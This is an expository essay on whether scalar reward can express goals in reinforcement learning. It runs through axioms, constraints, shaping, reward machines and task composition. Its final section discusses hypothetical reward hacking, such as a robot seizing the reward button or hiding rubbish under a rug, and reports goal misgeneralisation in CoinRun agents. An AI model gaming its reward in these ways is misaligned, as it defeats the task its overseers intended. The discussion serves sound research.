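This has the form the Markov reward theorem requires, with a discount of $e^{-\alpha r}$ that varies from step to step. It works because this person's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how much they already have.

For most cautious people, the best choice depends on how much they have already accumulated. Take someone whose utility is the square root of their total, and who must choose between a sure 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. Starting from 0, the sure 5 is worth √5 = 2.24 and the gamble is worth half of √11, or 1.66, so they should take the sure 5. Starting from 100, the sure 5 is worth 10.25 and the gamble 10.27, so they should gamble. A reward function can represent this preference if the running total is added to the state.

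In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues call this running total "stock". With discounting, a stock of c becomes (c + r)/γ after a reward of r, which keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones. Their method can then optimise for many goals that concern the whole distribution of returns, such as doing well in the worst cases or keeping several totals near a target. They trained one agent that could finish Pong with various specified scores, depending on its starting stock. They also show that stock doesn't make ordinary reward maximisation fully general, since classic dynamic programming still can't handle some of the goals their method can.

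### Limits on an average

Many practical problems involve limits as well as a goal. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent must maximise the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected totals of others within set bounds. Csaba Szepesvári argued in 2020 that such a problem can't generally be converted into an ordinary problem with a single reward.

Bowling and colleagues examine an example with two actions and four possible histories. In a version with illustrative numbers, a van makes two trips a day, each fast or slow. A fast trip delivers two extra parcels but uses half a litre more than its fuel allowance, and a slow trip uses half a litre less than the allowance. The owner wants as many extra parcels as possible, as long as average fuel use doesn't exceed the allowance.

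| Trips | Extra parcels | Fuel left over (litres) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, fast | 4 | −1 |
| Fast, slow | 2 | 0 |
| Slow, fast | 2 | 0 |
| Slow, slow | 0 | 1 |

A coin toss between "slow, fast" and "slow, slow" averages 1 parcel and leaves half a litre unused, so the owner prefers it to "fast, fast", which exceeds the allowance. If each option is then mixed equally with "slow, slow", the coin toss averages half a parcel, while "fast, fast" averages 2 parcels and exactly meets the allowance. The owner's preference reverses, which breaks independence.

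The goal also breaks continuity. The owner prefers "slow, fast" to "slow, slow", and "slow, slow" to "fast, fast". Continuity therefore requires some gamble between "slow, fast" and "fast, fast" to be exactly as good as "slow, slow". No such gamble exists, because any chance of "fast, fast" pushes the average over the allowance and makes the gamble unacceptable.

Adding a fuel penalty to the van's reward cannot make one fast trip and one slow trip the only best choice. If the penalty is less than 2 parcels a litre, two fast trips are best, and if it is more than 2, two slow trips are best. At exactly 2, all four options tie. If the van records its first trip, a designer can reward it for doing the opposite on the second. That makes the mixed plan best, but no reward can rank every gamble as the owner does.

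A limit that applies to each day is easier to express. The owner could give a utility of −10 to any day that exceeds the allowance and count parcels on all other days. That goal satisfies the four axioms, and the state only has to include the fuel used so far.

Limits on averages can also express goals that a single Markov reward can't. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward (2023)* proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some combination of several Markov rewards can pick out that set. The café owner, for example, could count jazz and folk separately and require both totals to be above zero. This requirement accepts JF and FJ and excludes JJ and FF, without any memory of the previous evening.

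### Several objectives at once

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver and colleagues argued that a single number can represent many kinds of goal, including weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They thought that methods designed for several objectives solve special cases of reward maximisation, and that a general solution would solve those cases too.

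In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply to Silver and colleagues that a single reward is a special case of a list of rewards, not the other way round. A single reward is a list with one entry, so a method that handles lists can also handle single rewards, but the reverse isn't always true.

Skalse and Abate study rules that rank policies by their expected returns on several rewards. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if the ranking matches a weighted sum of those rewards. A designer can therefore use a single reward to make safety count three times as much as speed. But except in trivial cases, the designer can't use one to rank policies by their lowest expected return, by how many targets they meet, or by safety first with speed only as a tie-breaker.

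Ranking policies by their worst score also breaks independence. Suppose a parent has one concert ticket and two children, and judges each allocation by the expected benefit to the child who does worse. Giving the ticket to either child scores 0, but tossing a coin gives each child half a ticket on average and scores 0.5. Since the parent is indifferent about which child gets the ticket, independence requires the toss to be no better than giving it to one of them.

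Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Evolution may optimise only reproduction, but the animals it produces have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain. They think these can't be combined into one reward because an animal must respond to pain immediately but can go hungry for hours or days. This argument seems weak. If the state includes how hungry and how hurt the animal is, a single reward can change the weight it gives each drive as the state changes. An animal with several drives may still combine them when it chooses.

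A better argument for separate rewards is that goals can change. An agent that receives separate scores for safety and speed can learn how its actions affect each, so it can adapt almost at once if its owner starts to care more about safety. An agent that has only received the sum has to learn again. But this argument is about how easily an agent can switch goals, and a single reward might still have expressed each goal at the time.

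### Strict priorities

A designer who puts safety strictly first rejects any trade-off between safety and speed. Shakerinava and colleagues formalise this with a "Safety First" axiom, under which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe one. This preference violates continuity, which requires some gamble between a good outcome and the bad one to be exactly as good as a mediocre but safe outcome. A reward function that can also use memory of past events still cannot represent the preference.

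In the 1950s, Melvin Hausner showed that if preferences satisfy the other three axioms but not continuity, utilities become lists of numbers compared in order, like the letters of words in a dictionary. A later number matters only if all the earlier ones tie. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to sequences of steps. With a single disastrous outcome, the list needs only two numbers, the probability of avoiding disaster and then the expected reward. A route with a 5 percent risk of disaster and a reward of 1 is preferred to any route with a 10 percent risk, whatever its reward. If two routes both have a 10 percent risk, the one with more reward is preferred.

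As with a single reward, a goal with strict priorities has a policy that is best from every starting state and never needs to randomise or remember the past, provided there are finitely many states and actions and the discounts are below 1. In constrained problems, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to the independence axiom, which strict priorities satisfy and limits on averages do not.

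A large penalty for disaster often produces the same ranking as a rule that minimises the risk of disaster first and uses reward only to break ties. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 100 and any two routes with different risks differ by at least 5 percentage points. With a penalty of more than 2,000, the safer route always ranks higher, because a 5-point difference in risk changes the expected penalty by more than 100, which outweighs any difference in reward. This method fails if the agent can choose between risks that are arbitrarily close, for example by randomising between routes.

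It isn't clear that many people want strict priorities. Someone who put safety strictly before speed would accept any loss of speed to reduce the risk by one in a billion. Speed would affect their choice only when two options had exactly equal estimated risks, which almost never happens. People who say that safety comes first still accept small risks for convenience, such as crossing the road to buy a coffee. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that cases without trade-offs may be uncommon in practice.

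### What could have happened

The owner of a cleaning robot wants it to always be able to return to its charger. In one building the storeroom door locks behind the robot, and in another it stays unlocked. Suppose the robot spends all day in the storeroom in both buildings and never tries the door. Its observations and actions may be the same in both, but it could have returned to the charger only in the second.

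Skalse and Abate call such goals modal because they concern what is possible as well as what happens. These goals don't fit the assumption that a goal ranks histories without referring to the environment. A better memory wouldn't help the robot, because its past can be the same whether or not it can reach the charger. But the designer could record in the state whether the charger is within reach, and give a reward of −1 whenever it isn't.

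Skalse and Abate prove that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies exactly as a modal goal does. But if the goal really depends on what is possible, no single reward does so in every environment. The designer would have to make a new list, for each building, of the states from which the robot can get back. Skalse and Abate object that this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is supposed to let people set tasks in environments they don't fully understand.

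That objection is fair for a fixed reward, but perhaps not for reward in general. A model-based agent could use what it has learned about doors to work out whether it can get back, and compute its own reward from that. The designer would then supply a rule for producing rewards rather than the rewards. Skalse and Abate themselves outline a possible way to train agents on modal goals.

Being able to return can matter even if the robot never needs to, so a reward for staying charged may not be enough. Skalse and Abate point out that a simulation used in training may underestimate how dangerous some states are. Telling the robot to avoid places from which it could easily get into trouble gives it a margin for error that a penalty for actual trouble might not. People also often value being free to leave a place even if they never intend to go.

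### Values that resist comparison

Completeness is the easiest axiom to overlook, because it requires only that someone be able to compare any two options. Bowling and colleagues refer to the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether virtues such as justice and mercy can be compared. A judge might be unable to say, even after careful thought, whether a just or a merciful sentence is better.

A small change to one of the sentences can test whether the judge finds the two equally good. If so, making the merciful sentence one day shorter should make it the better of the two. If the judge still can't rank them, they weren't equal. A single reward can't represent two options that are neither equal nor ranked, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Memory of past sentences doesn't supply the missing ranking.

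How much this matters depends on what the reward has to do. Abel and colleagues allow Alice's ranking to be partial and require the reward to respect only the comparisons she has made, so leaving comparisons out makes her task easier to express. The problem arises when the judge wants the agent to recognise that neither sentence is better. An agent that maximises reward will treat the comparison as settled, and may impose the merciful sentence every time because it scores 0.01 more.

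An alternative is to give the agent several rewards and let it prefer one option to another only if it does at least as well on all of them. In 1962, Robert Aumann developed a theory of utility that doesn't assume any two options can be compared. But the agent may be left with several options and no way to choose between them, so someone has to add a rule for choosing, such as asking the judge.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* criticises three assumptions, including the reward hypothesis. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want the field to give up the other two, but they recommend that it keep using reward to describe goals while recognising the conditions this depends on.

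### Whether it is irrational to break the axioms

Bowling and colleagues claim only that reward can express goals that meet their conditions, which they regard as conditions of rationality. A defender of the reward hypothesis could therefore dismiss the counterexamples as irrational. This reply isn't convincing for the fifth axiom, because wanting different music in two rooms isn't irrational, and the difficulty disappears once the state includes what the pianist played last.

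The defence is stronger for independence. Suppose the van's owner tosses a coin to choose between two fast trips and two slow ones. The plan averages 2 parcels and meets the allowance. If the coin selects the fast trips, the day will exceed the allowance, and the owner would have refused those trips if they had considered them on their own. They must either make the trips anyway or abandon the plan they approved before the toss. Someone whose preferences satisfy independence doesn't face this conflict.

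The conflict seems less serious if the owner has a thousand vans and sends half of them out fast. The average is then an actual amount of fuel, and no driver has a reason to turn back. But the owner's goal now concerns the fleet's total, so a utility function over the fleet's whole day could express it. The goal is therefore rational, though no single van's trips determine the reward.

A similar reply works for the parent with the concert ticket. The coin toss is part of what happens, so a history in which a child loses a fair toss can have higher utility than one in which the parent picks the other child without a toss. Independence then holds, because the two histories are different outcomes.

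But if we can always add detail to the outcomes until the axioms hold, the axioms exclude nothing, and the claim that every rational goal fits them is empty. So there has to be some limit on which details count. The parent can explain why a fair procedure matters to the children, but the busker would have to explain why the odds she faced that morning should decide whether she accepts another gamble when the coins in her hat are the same either way.

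## The structure and content that reward numbers leave out

A reward that ranks every policy correctly can still leave out things people usually count as part of a goal, such as what the goal is about and how it combines with other goals. Abel and Ho explain why by comparing goals with sentences. "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" have different forms but describe the same event. Similarly, Abel and Ho treat a reward as the form of a goal and a ranking of policies as its meaning, so two different rewards have the same meaning if they rank all policies alike.

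On this view, a reward of 7 has meaning only in relation to the other rewards available. If the rat in the corridor gets 7 for reaching the cheese and 0 for everything else, it should head for the cheese. If it can also get 20 for touching the left-hand wall, which ends the run, it should head for the wall instead. If it gets 7 for every step, it should avoid the cheese, because reaching it ends the run and the rewards stop.

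### Different rewards with the same best policy

Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies a less obvious change that also preserves the best policy. The paper studies reward shaping, in which a designer adds small rewards along the way so that an agent learns faster.

Shaping can easily change the goal by accident. Suppose a designer gives the rat a bonus of 0.5 for every step towards the cheese, with γ at 0.9. Walking straight there earns 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1.5 = 2.17. But a rat that paces back and forth between two squares collects the bonus on every other step forever, which is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.81) = 2.63. Abel and Ho describe a similar problem for a marathon runner whose intermediate goal is to beat the previous day's time. The runner earns the most reward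 by repeatedly improving and slipping back, unless slipping back carries a penalty.

Ng and colleagues worked out what form the penalty must take. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward for moving from s to s′:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the corridor, the potential could be 0 at the left-hand wall, 1 on the starting square, 2 on the middle square and 3 on the square beside the cheese. It has to be 0 on the cheese square, where the run ends.

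| Step | Original reward | Extra reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Middle to beside the cheese | 0 | 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Beside the cheese to cheese | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 | −2 |

The rat should still take the last step even though it now gets −2 for reaching the cheese, because waiting beside the cheese earns 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3 on every step, or −3 in total. The return for "always step right" falls from 0.81 to 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.81 × 2 = −0.19, and the coin-tossing policy's value falls from 0.61 to −0.39. Both lose 1, the potential of the starting square. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that all the later potentials cancel in the discounted sum, so every policy loses the same amount.

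Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward for moving between states that lacks this form will lead the agent away from the best policy for some combination of environment and original reward. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) adds that if an extra reward never changes which policies are best, it never changes the rest of the ranking either. So by Abel and Ho's standard, the odd-looking rewards in the table mean the same as just a reward of 1 at the cheese.

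The two rewards still differ in how quickly a rat can learn from them. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding such a reward has the same effect on learning as starting with different estimates. Suppose one rat gets the extra reward and starts with all its estimates at 0, while another gets only the original reward but starts with the potentials as its estimates. On the first step right, the first rat's prediction error is 0.8 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.8, and the second rat's is 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. The two rats keep making the same corrections throughout learning. This kind of shaping therefore hints at which squares are promising without changing the goal.

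### What a ranking of policies discards

If a goal's meaning is a ranking of policies, then any difference between two rewards that give the same ranking is not part of the goal. This seems right for the potentials in the corridor but is harder to accept for some other differences.

Goals can be combined, but the behaviours that best serve each goal don't combine in the same way. Abel and Ho imagine a rat with a big cheese ahead of it and two small ones, blue and pink, on either side. The best path to the big cheese and the blue one bends one way, and the best path to the big cheese and the pink one bends the other way. Averaging the two paths sends the rat straight to the big cheese, past both small ones. A rat that wants all three has to combine the goals first and then plan a path.

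Adding the rewards for the two goals works better here, since a rat rewarded for every cheese will collect all three if the small ones are worth the detour. But the result depends on how much each goal matters compared with the other, which the separate rankings of policies don't show. Suppose a rat can reach either cheese or water but not both. If one reward gives 1 for cheese and another gives 2 for water, a rat maximising their sum goes to the water. Multiplying the cheese reward by ten doesn't change its ranking of policies, so by Abel and Ho's standard it still expresses the same goal, but the rat now goes to the cheese.

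Goals also differ in what they are about. Abel and Ho compare the goal of eating out less with the goal of cooking at home more. For someone who has dinner every night, always in a restaurant or in their own kitchen, a reward of −1 for each restaurant meal ranks their plans exactly as a reward of 1 for each home-cooked meal does. Abel and Ho suggest that the second goal is easier to plan for, because thinking of one dish to cook is easier than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid. The two goals also differ when a friend invites the person to dinner. That meal is neither in a restaurant nor cooked at home, so it gets 0 under both rewards, the same as a home-cooked meal under the first reward but the same as a restaurant meal under the second.

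New knowledge can separate two goals in the same way. Suppose a runner believes that running slowly is the only way to avoid injury. Either a reward of −10 for an injury or a reward of 1 for each slow run would then lead them to run slowly. If they learn that stretching also prevents injuries, only the injury penalty gives them a reason to stretch.

Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it preserves the ranking whatever the actions lead to. The eating and running examples involve a weaker equivalence, which holds only for the options and beliefs a person has now. It is clear what a reward of −10 for an injury is about, at least to whoever wrote it, but an agent that receives only the number has to work this out.

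### Values that keep track of the outcome

A goal-conditioned policy takes the desired end state as an extra input, so the same policy could send a rat to either end of the corridor. *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse et al., 2020) uses a related idea to combine goals with "and", "or" and "not".

Suppose a robot in a café can fetch any of four drinks, and the run ends when it picks one up. Each step subtracts 1 from the total reward, and picking up a drink that fits the task adds 10. The robot has learned two tasks, "fetch a coffee" and "fetch something hot", and now gets an order for a hot coffee. An ordinary value function stores one number per task for the robot's current position. The nearest coffee is iced and one step away, so the value for "coffee" is 9. The nearest hot drink is a tea two steps away, so the value for "hot" is 8. Neither number helps the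 robot with the new order, because the only hot coffee is eight steps away and has a value of 2.

An extended value function stores a separate value for each end state, including those that the task doesn't reward.

| Drink | Steps away | "Coffee" | "Hot" | Lower of the two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot coffee | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Iced coffee | 1 | 9 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| Hot tea | 2 | −2 | 8 | −2 | 3 |
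| Iced tea | 3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

For "coffee and hot", the robot takes the lower of the two values for each drink, then chooses the drink with the highest result, the hot coffee. For "coffee or hot", it takes the higher value for each drink. For "not coffee", it adds each drink's value under a task that rewards every drink to its value under a task that rewards none, then subtracts its value for "coffee". For iced tea, that gives 7 + 3 − 3 = 7. From the two tasks it has learned, the robot can work out how to act for any of the 16 possible sets of drinks without further training.

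*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (2026) reports that earlier work approximated "and" by averaging value functions. Averaging would have sent the robot to the iced coffee. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that their method, the Boolean task algebra, gives exactly the right values under certain assumptions about the tasks. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the algebra is designed for problems of reaching an end state by the shortest path. It cannot express "a coffee and then a tea", because each run ends with one drink.

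### Goals that unfold over time

Linear temporal logic is a formal language for statements about sequences of events. It adds four operators to "and", "or" and "not": "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". The task of fetching a coffee and taking it to the office becomes "eventually (coffee, and eventually the office)". A designer who also wants the robot to stay off a wet floor can add "and always not the wet floor". Each formula is true or false of a whole trajectory, and the agent tries to maximise the probability of making it true.

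A reward machine represents such a task as a small set of states with rules for moving between them. The machine for "coffee, then the office" starts in a state called "no coffee" and moves to "has coffee" when the robot reaches the kitchen. If the robot then reaches the office while the machine is in "has coffee", the machine gives a reward of 1 and moves to a third state, "finished". If the robot arrives without coffee, the machine gives no reward and stays in "no coffee". To make spills count, the designer could add a rule that moves the machine from "has coffee" back to "no coffee" whenever the robot steps on the wet floor.

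In a hall between the kitchen and the office, a robot that tracked only its own position couldn't determine which way to turn. The machine's state supplies the missing memory, as state augmentation did in the example of one coffee and one tea, but the designer also writes down what each piece of memory stands for.

These labels help when tasks share parts. A robot that has learned to get coffee can use that skill in "coffee, then the meeting room", because the first rule of the machine is the same in both tasks. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* describes Skill Machines, a later system that combines the two approaches by building each skill with "and", "or" and "not" and using a reward machine to order them. An agent can then carry out a new sequence without training on it.

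### Goals as programs

People invent much stranger goals than fetching coffee. Gareth Wild, for example, set out to park in every space in his supermarket's car park. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) collected playful goals like this and tried to write them as short programs that award points.

Participants explored a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys, and each described a game that one person could play there. The researchers translated 98 of the games into programs by hand. Each program has a section on what counts as playing and a section on scoring, and may also specify how to prepare the room and when the game ends. In a throwing game, a throw might count only if the player holds a ball and lets go of it, and the ball lands in the bin. Replacing "bin" with "bed" gives a different game with the same structure.

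The programs show how much people reuse the same structures. The researchers counted 126 distinct structures, ignoring which objects were involved. The five most common made up almost half of all occurrences, while 63 appeared only once. A table of rewards for every situation in the bedroom could award the same points, but nobody could easily see from the table that two games both involved a throw.

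Davidson and colleagues then built a model that generates games by altering and recombining programs, using the 98 human games to learn what makes a game plausible. A hundred new participants rated a mixture of human and model games for qualities such as fun and creativity, without knowing where each came from. Ratings didn't differ significantly between the human games and the model's games of the same general types. Raters found the model's other games, whose types no participant had invented, less human-like and less fun. The raters agreed with one another only weakly, so the study could have missed small differences between the human games and the model games that resembled them.

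The study shows that programs can represent a wide range of goals, but it favoured goals that suit programs, because the researchers asked for games with a scoring system and left out those that needed too much subjective judgement. They acknowledge that translating the game descriptions into programs probably lost something. They also say it isn't obvious how to write a goal like "I want to do well in school" as a program, and suggest that it might correspond to a range of programs, each with some probability.

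### Comparing the languages

Rohan Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying goals in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They define one method as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They settled this question for all 289 ordered pairs and found no simple order from weakest to strongest. Temporal logic and reward machines, for example, can each express rankings that the other can't.

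Temporal logic is poorly suited to expressing degrees of preference. In a deterministic café environment, a customer who prefers coffee to tea and tea to water has three policies to rank. A formula is either true or false of each policy, so at least two of them must tie. A reward machine can rank all three by assigning them rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

Reward machines can't fully represent the goal of eventually reaching a state. Suppose a rat is beside some cheese, and at each step it moves to the cheese with probability p and otherwise stays put. If p is above 0, however small, the rat is certain to reach the cheese eventually, so the formula "eventually cheese" gives it a perfect score. If p is 0, the score is 0. The expected return from a reward machine can't jump like this, because a tiny change in the policy changes the return only slightly. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a reward of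 1 at the cheese, the expected return is about 0.01 when p is 0.001 and 1 when p is 1. No reward machine can give every rat with p above 0 the same score and also rank them all above a rat that never moves.

Few people would mind this limitation in practice, since someone who wants the cheese would normally prefer to get it within the rat's lifetime. Other differences matter more. Subramani and colleagues show that a threshold on expected return can express a goal such as "arrive on time with at least a 50 percent chance", with no credit for exceeding 50 percent. Giving each trajectory a value and maximising the average can't express this goal, because it always favours a higher chance of a better trajectory.

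Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive methods in their ordering are feasible to optimise in general, although they didn't test this. One of these methods can use a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which would mean 5 × 3 × 5 = 75 reward functions for the corridor alone. The comparison also assumes a fixed discount and policies that depend only on the current state.

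The comparison covers only rankings, so it can't show which languages preserve the structure of a goal. For example, Subramani and colleagues prove that some function of the return can express any goal that gives each trajectory a value. They choose rewards that give every possible trajectory a different return, and the function maps each return to the value of its trajectory. The rewards only identify the trajectory, so nobody could learn anything about the goal by reading them.

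### Goals that shape what an agent notices

All these languages start from a given set of states and specify which are desirable. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) argues that an agent's goals also determine which states it distinguishes. Someone crossing a busy road needs to notice the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi there needs to notice which cars are free. The paper takes this idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of around the seventh century, who thought that people group things under one concept when they serve the same purpose, so that anything that holds water can be a cup to a thirsty person.

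Like Bowling and colleagues, Amir and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of lotteries over histories, which they call distributions over experiences. They don't require the ranking to satisfy the axioms that would let a reward represent it. Distributions that the goal ranks as equally good form a "telic state". For someone who only wants to get to the park, all the routes there belong to one telic state. If they also want a coffee on the way, the routes divide into those that pass the café and those that don't. An agent learns by changing its policy until the distribution of experiences it produces is close to one in a desirable telic state.

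Abel and Ho discuss a similar effect on models of the world. Someone planning a drive through a familiar town will probably leave the cycle paths out of their mental map, because including them would not change the route. In this example, the goal simplifies a map the driver already has. Amir and colleagues make the stronger claim that agents construct their states from their goals, and that these states needn't approximate one true description of the environment.

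They argue that their approach has a practical advantage for long tasks. Suppose a rat gets food only if it visits several places in order and within set times. They say learning this with Markov states and a suitable reward would generally require exponentially many states, because the rat must remember whether it has visited each place and how long ago. This seems to overstate the difficulty. Ten places have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of visited and unvisited, but if the order is fixed, the rat only needs to track how far through the list it is and how long ago it reached the last place. With a limit of 20 steps between places, a reward machine would need about 200 states. The number of states would grow exponentially if the rat could visit the places in any order.

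The harder problem is how the rat discovers what to remember when food is rare. Amir and colleagues predict that an agent with telic states would learn such tasks faster, because its goal determines which features are relevant. But they assume that the rat already represents its goal in detail, including the places and time limits, whereas a learner that receives only a reward has to discover these. So the comparison mostly shows how useful it is to know the goal in advance, and an agent with a reward machine could also have that knowledge.

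Telic states can't replace ordinary states entirely either. The person walking to the park may not care which route they take, but they still have to know which street they are on to decide where to turn.

### Translating goals back into rewards

A defender of the reward hypothesis can point out that many of these languages still produce a reward. Reward machines output numbers. Davidson and colleagues' software turns each program into a similar machine, which follows a player's actions and awards points. In *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types*, Dhakan, Merrick and colleagues (2018) defined rewards for four common types of goal. To maintain a state, for example, their robot gets a higher reward when it is within a set distance of that state and a lower one otherwise. They also combined such rewards to teach the robot more complex behaviour.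 The defender can therefore treat the richer languages as convenient ways of writing rewards, much as programming languages are convenient ways of writing instructions for a processor.

The reply is right about a large class of goals. If a designer can write a goal as a reward machine, and the agent's state includes the machine's state, then the reward depends only on the latest step. Ordinary methods such as Q-learning can use that reward, and the translation preserves the ranking of policies. But not every goal can be translated this way, as "eventually cheese" shows, and nobody has yet written a convincing program for the goal of doing well in school.

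Translating the task description into reward numbers loses information, much as keeping only a program's machine code does. Suppose the café and the office together have 50 squares. The reward for "coffee, then the office" is then a table with an entry for each square and each of the machine's three states, or 150 entries, with a 1 for reaching the office with coffee and a 0 everywhere else. The table doesn't record that "has coffee" refers to coffee, or that getting the coffee is a separate part of the task. To change the order to tea, the designer can edit one word in the original description, but a robot that has learned only from the numbers may have to start again by trial and error.

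This loss affects the agent more than the designer, who still has the original description and can translate it again whenever the task changes. The designer could also give the robot the description as an input alongside the reward. The robot would then have access to the goal's structure, though it might still learn to ignore it. Even without the description, a robot might work out that the coffee has to come first and use that knowledge when someone moves the kitchen.

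## Why the reward does not settle what a trained agent pursues

What the café robot works out about coffee depends on how training changes the neural network that controls it. In a common family of training methods, called policy gradients, the reward sets how much each action the agent tries will change the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. This is a narrower role than people often describe, in which the designer gives the agent a goal by writing a reward that the agent learns to want.

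### What reward does during training

A policy network takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each action. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, lets the agent act for a whole run and then adjusts the parameters, θ, once for each step of the run:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the network gave to the action it took, and α is the learning rate. The term beginning with ∇ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely in that state. The update multiplies this term by $G_t$, the return from that step onwards. A large positive return makes the action much more likely, a return of 0 changes nothing, and a negative return makes the action less likely.

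Suppose the rat is on the square beside the cheese and its policy there has a single parameter, θ. It steps right with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and otherwise stays put, so at θ = 0 the two are equally likely. For a step to the right, the ∇ term is 1 − p. If α is 1 and the rat steps right and gets a reward of 1, θ rises by 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and p rises to 0.62. A second success adds 0.38 to θ and raises p to 0.71.

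The rat now goes to the cheese more often, but only one number has changed, and that number doesn't refer to cheese or reward. If the experimenter stopped training and removed the reward, the rat would keep stepping right with a probability of 0.71. Some designers also feed the latest reward into the network, but the method doesn't require this.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular refinement, adds a second network called the critic, which predicts future reward. Training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic predicted. The actor, the network that chooses actions, doesn't need the critic once training is over, so engineers can delete it without changing what the agent does.

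Averaged over many runs, these updates move the parameters in the direction that raises the expected return. The reward therefore determines which behaviour training favours, but not how the network produces it. Two networks that behave alike in training may behave differently afterwards.

### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues from this that an agent can know what causes its reward and still have no reason to seek it. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Its network is processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so the resulting updates strengthen computations that deal with them. The robot may later work out that the button causes the updates. Turner thinks it would still have no reason to seize the button, because training has never reinforced thoughts about getting updates.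 Pressing the button would also train the robot to press it again, so less rubbish would reach the bin.

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. The robot would meet this definition if it pressed the button and left the rubbish on the floor. The definition concerns choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally.

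The essay claims that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning won't come to value reward above everything else. It also claims that reward shouldn't be understood as a measure of how good an outcome is, because its real function is to reinforce some computations and not others. This second claim seems too strong. The theorems of Bowling and colleagues show that a reward can rank policies exactly as a designer does, and the same number can also scale a training update. But the designer's use of reward to express a ranking doesn't imply that the agent shares that ranking.

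One objection to the first claim is that some algorithms provably find the policy with the most reward. If such a proof applied to the robot, the robot would end up pressing the button. Turner replies that the proofs assume an agent that explores every possibility, and that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

Turner disputes another objection, that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects agents for getting reward. Turner's counterexample is that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and people mostly care about other things. If the robot gets reward exactly when it bins some rubbish, training selects just as strongly for binning rubbish as for getting reward.

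This answer depends on the word "exactly". If the person sometimes presses the reward button when the robot has only hidden the rubbish under a rug, training favours a robot that hides rubbish whenever that is easier, which puts a robot that cares about clean floors at a disadvantage. Whether Turner is right about a particular system depends heavily on how often the reward and the task differ in this way, and on whether the agent can notice when they do.

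Turner has also limited the argument, adding a note in September 2023 that the essay addresses model-free policy gradients, including PPO and REINFORCE. An agent built to search for the plan with the highest predicted reward is a different case, since it maximises reward by design. In the original essay, Turner also concedes that training on a wide range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward, because such thoughts could help with all of them, and that he had not analysed agents that begin as pretrained language models. Both concessions are relevant to today's language models, which are pretrained and then trained on a wide range of tasks.

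### The coin and the right-hand wall

Even if the reward is always correct, it may fit more than one goal. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, a reward of 10 for touching it and a reward of 10 for reaching the end give the same numbers at the same moments on every level. The training update uses only these numbers, so the agent would end up with the same parameters whichever of the two the designer meant to reward.

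If someone then moves the coin, what the agent does depends on things other than the reward, such as the architecture of its network and which features are easier to learn. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents on randomly generated levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

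Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for something other than the intended goal. An agent that fell into pits whenever the coin moved would instead have lost capability. To separate the two formally, they ask whether an agent's path is more probable if it is maximising some reward or following a fixed rule with no goal. This tests behaviour, so an agent can pass without having an internal goal.

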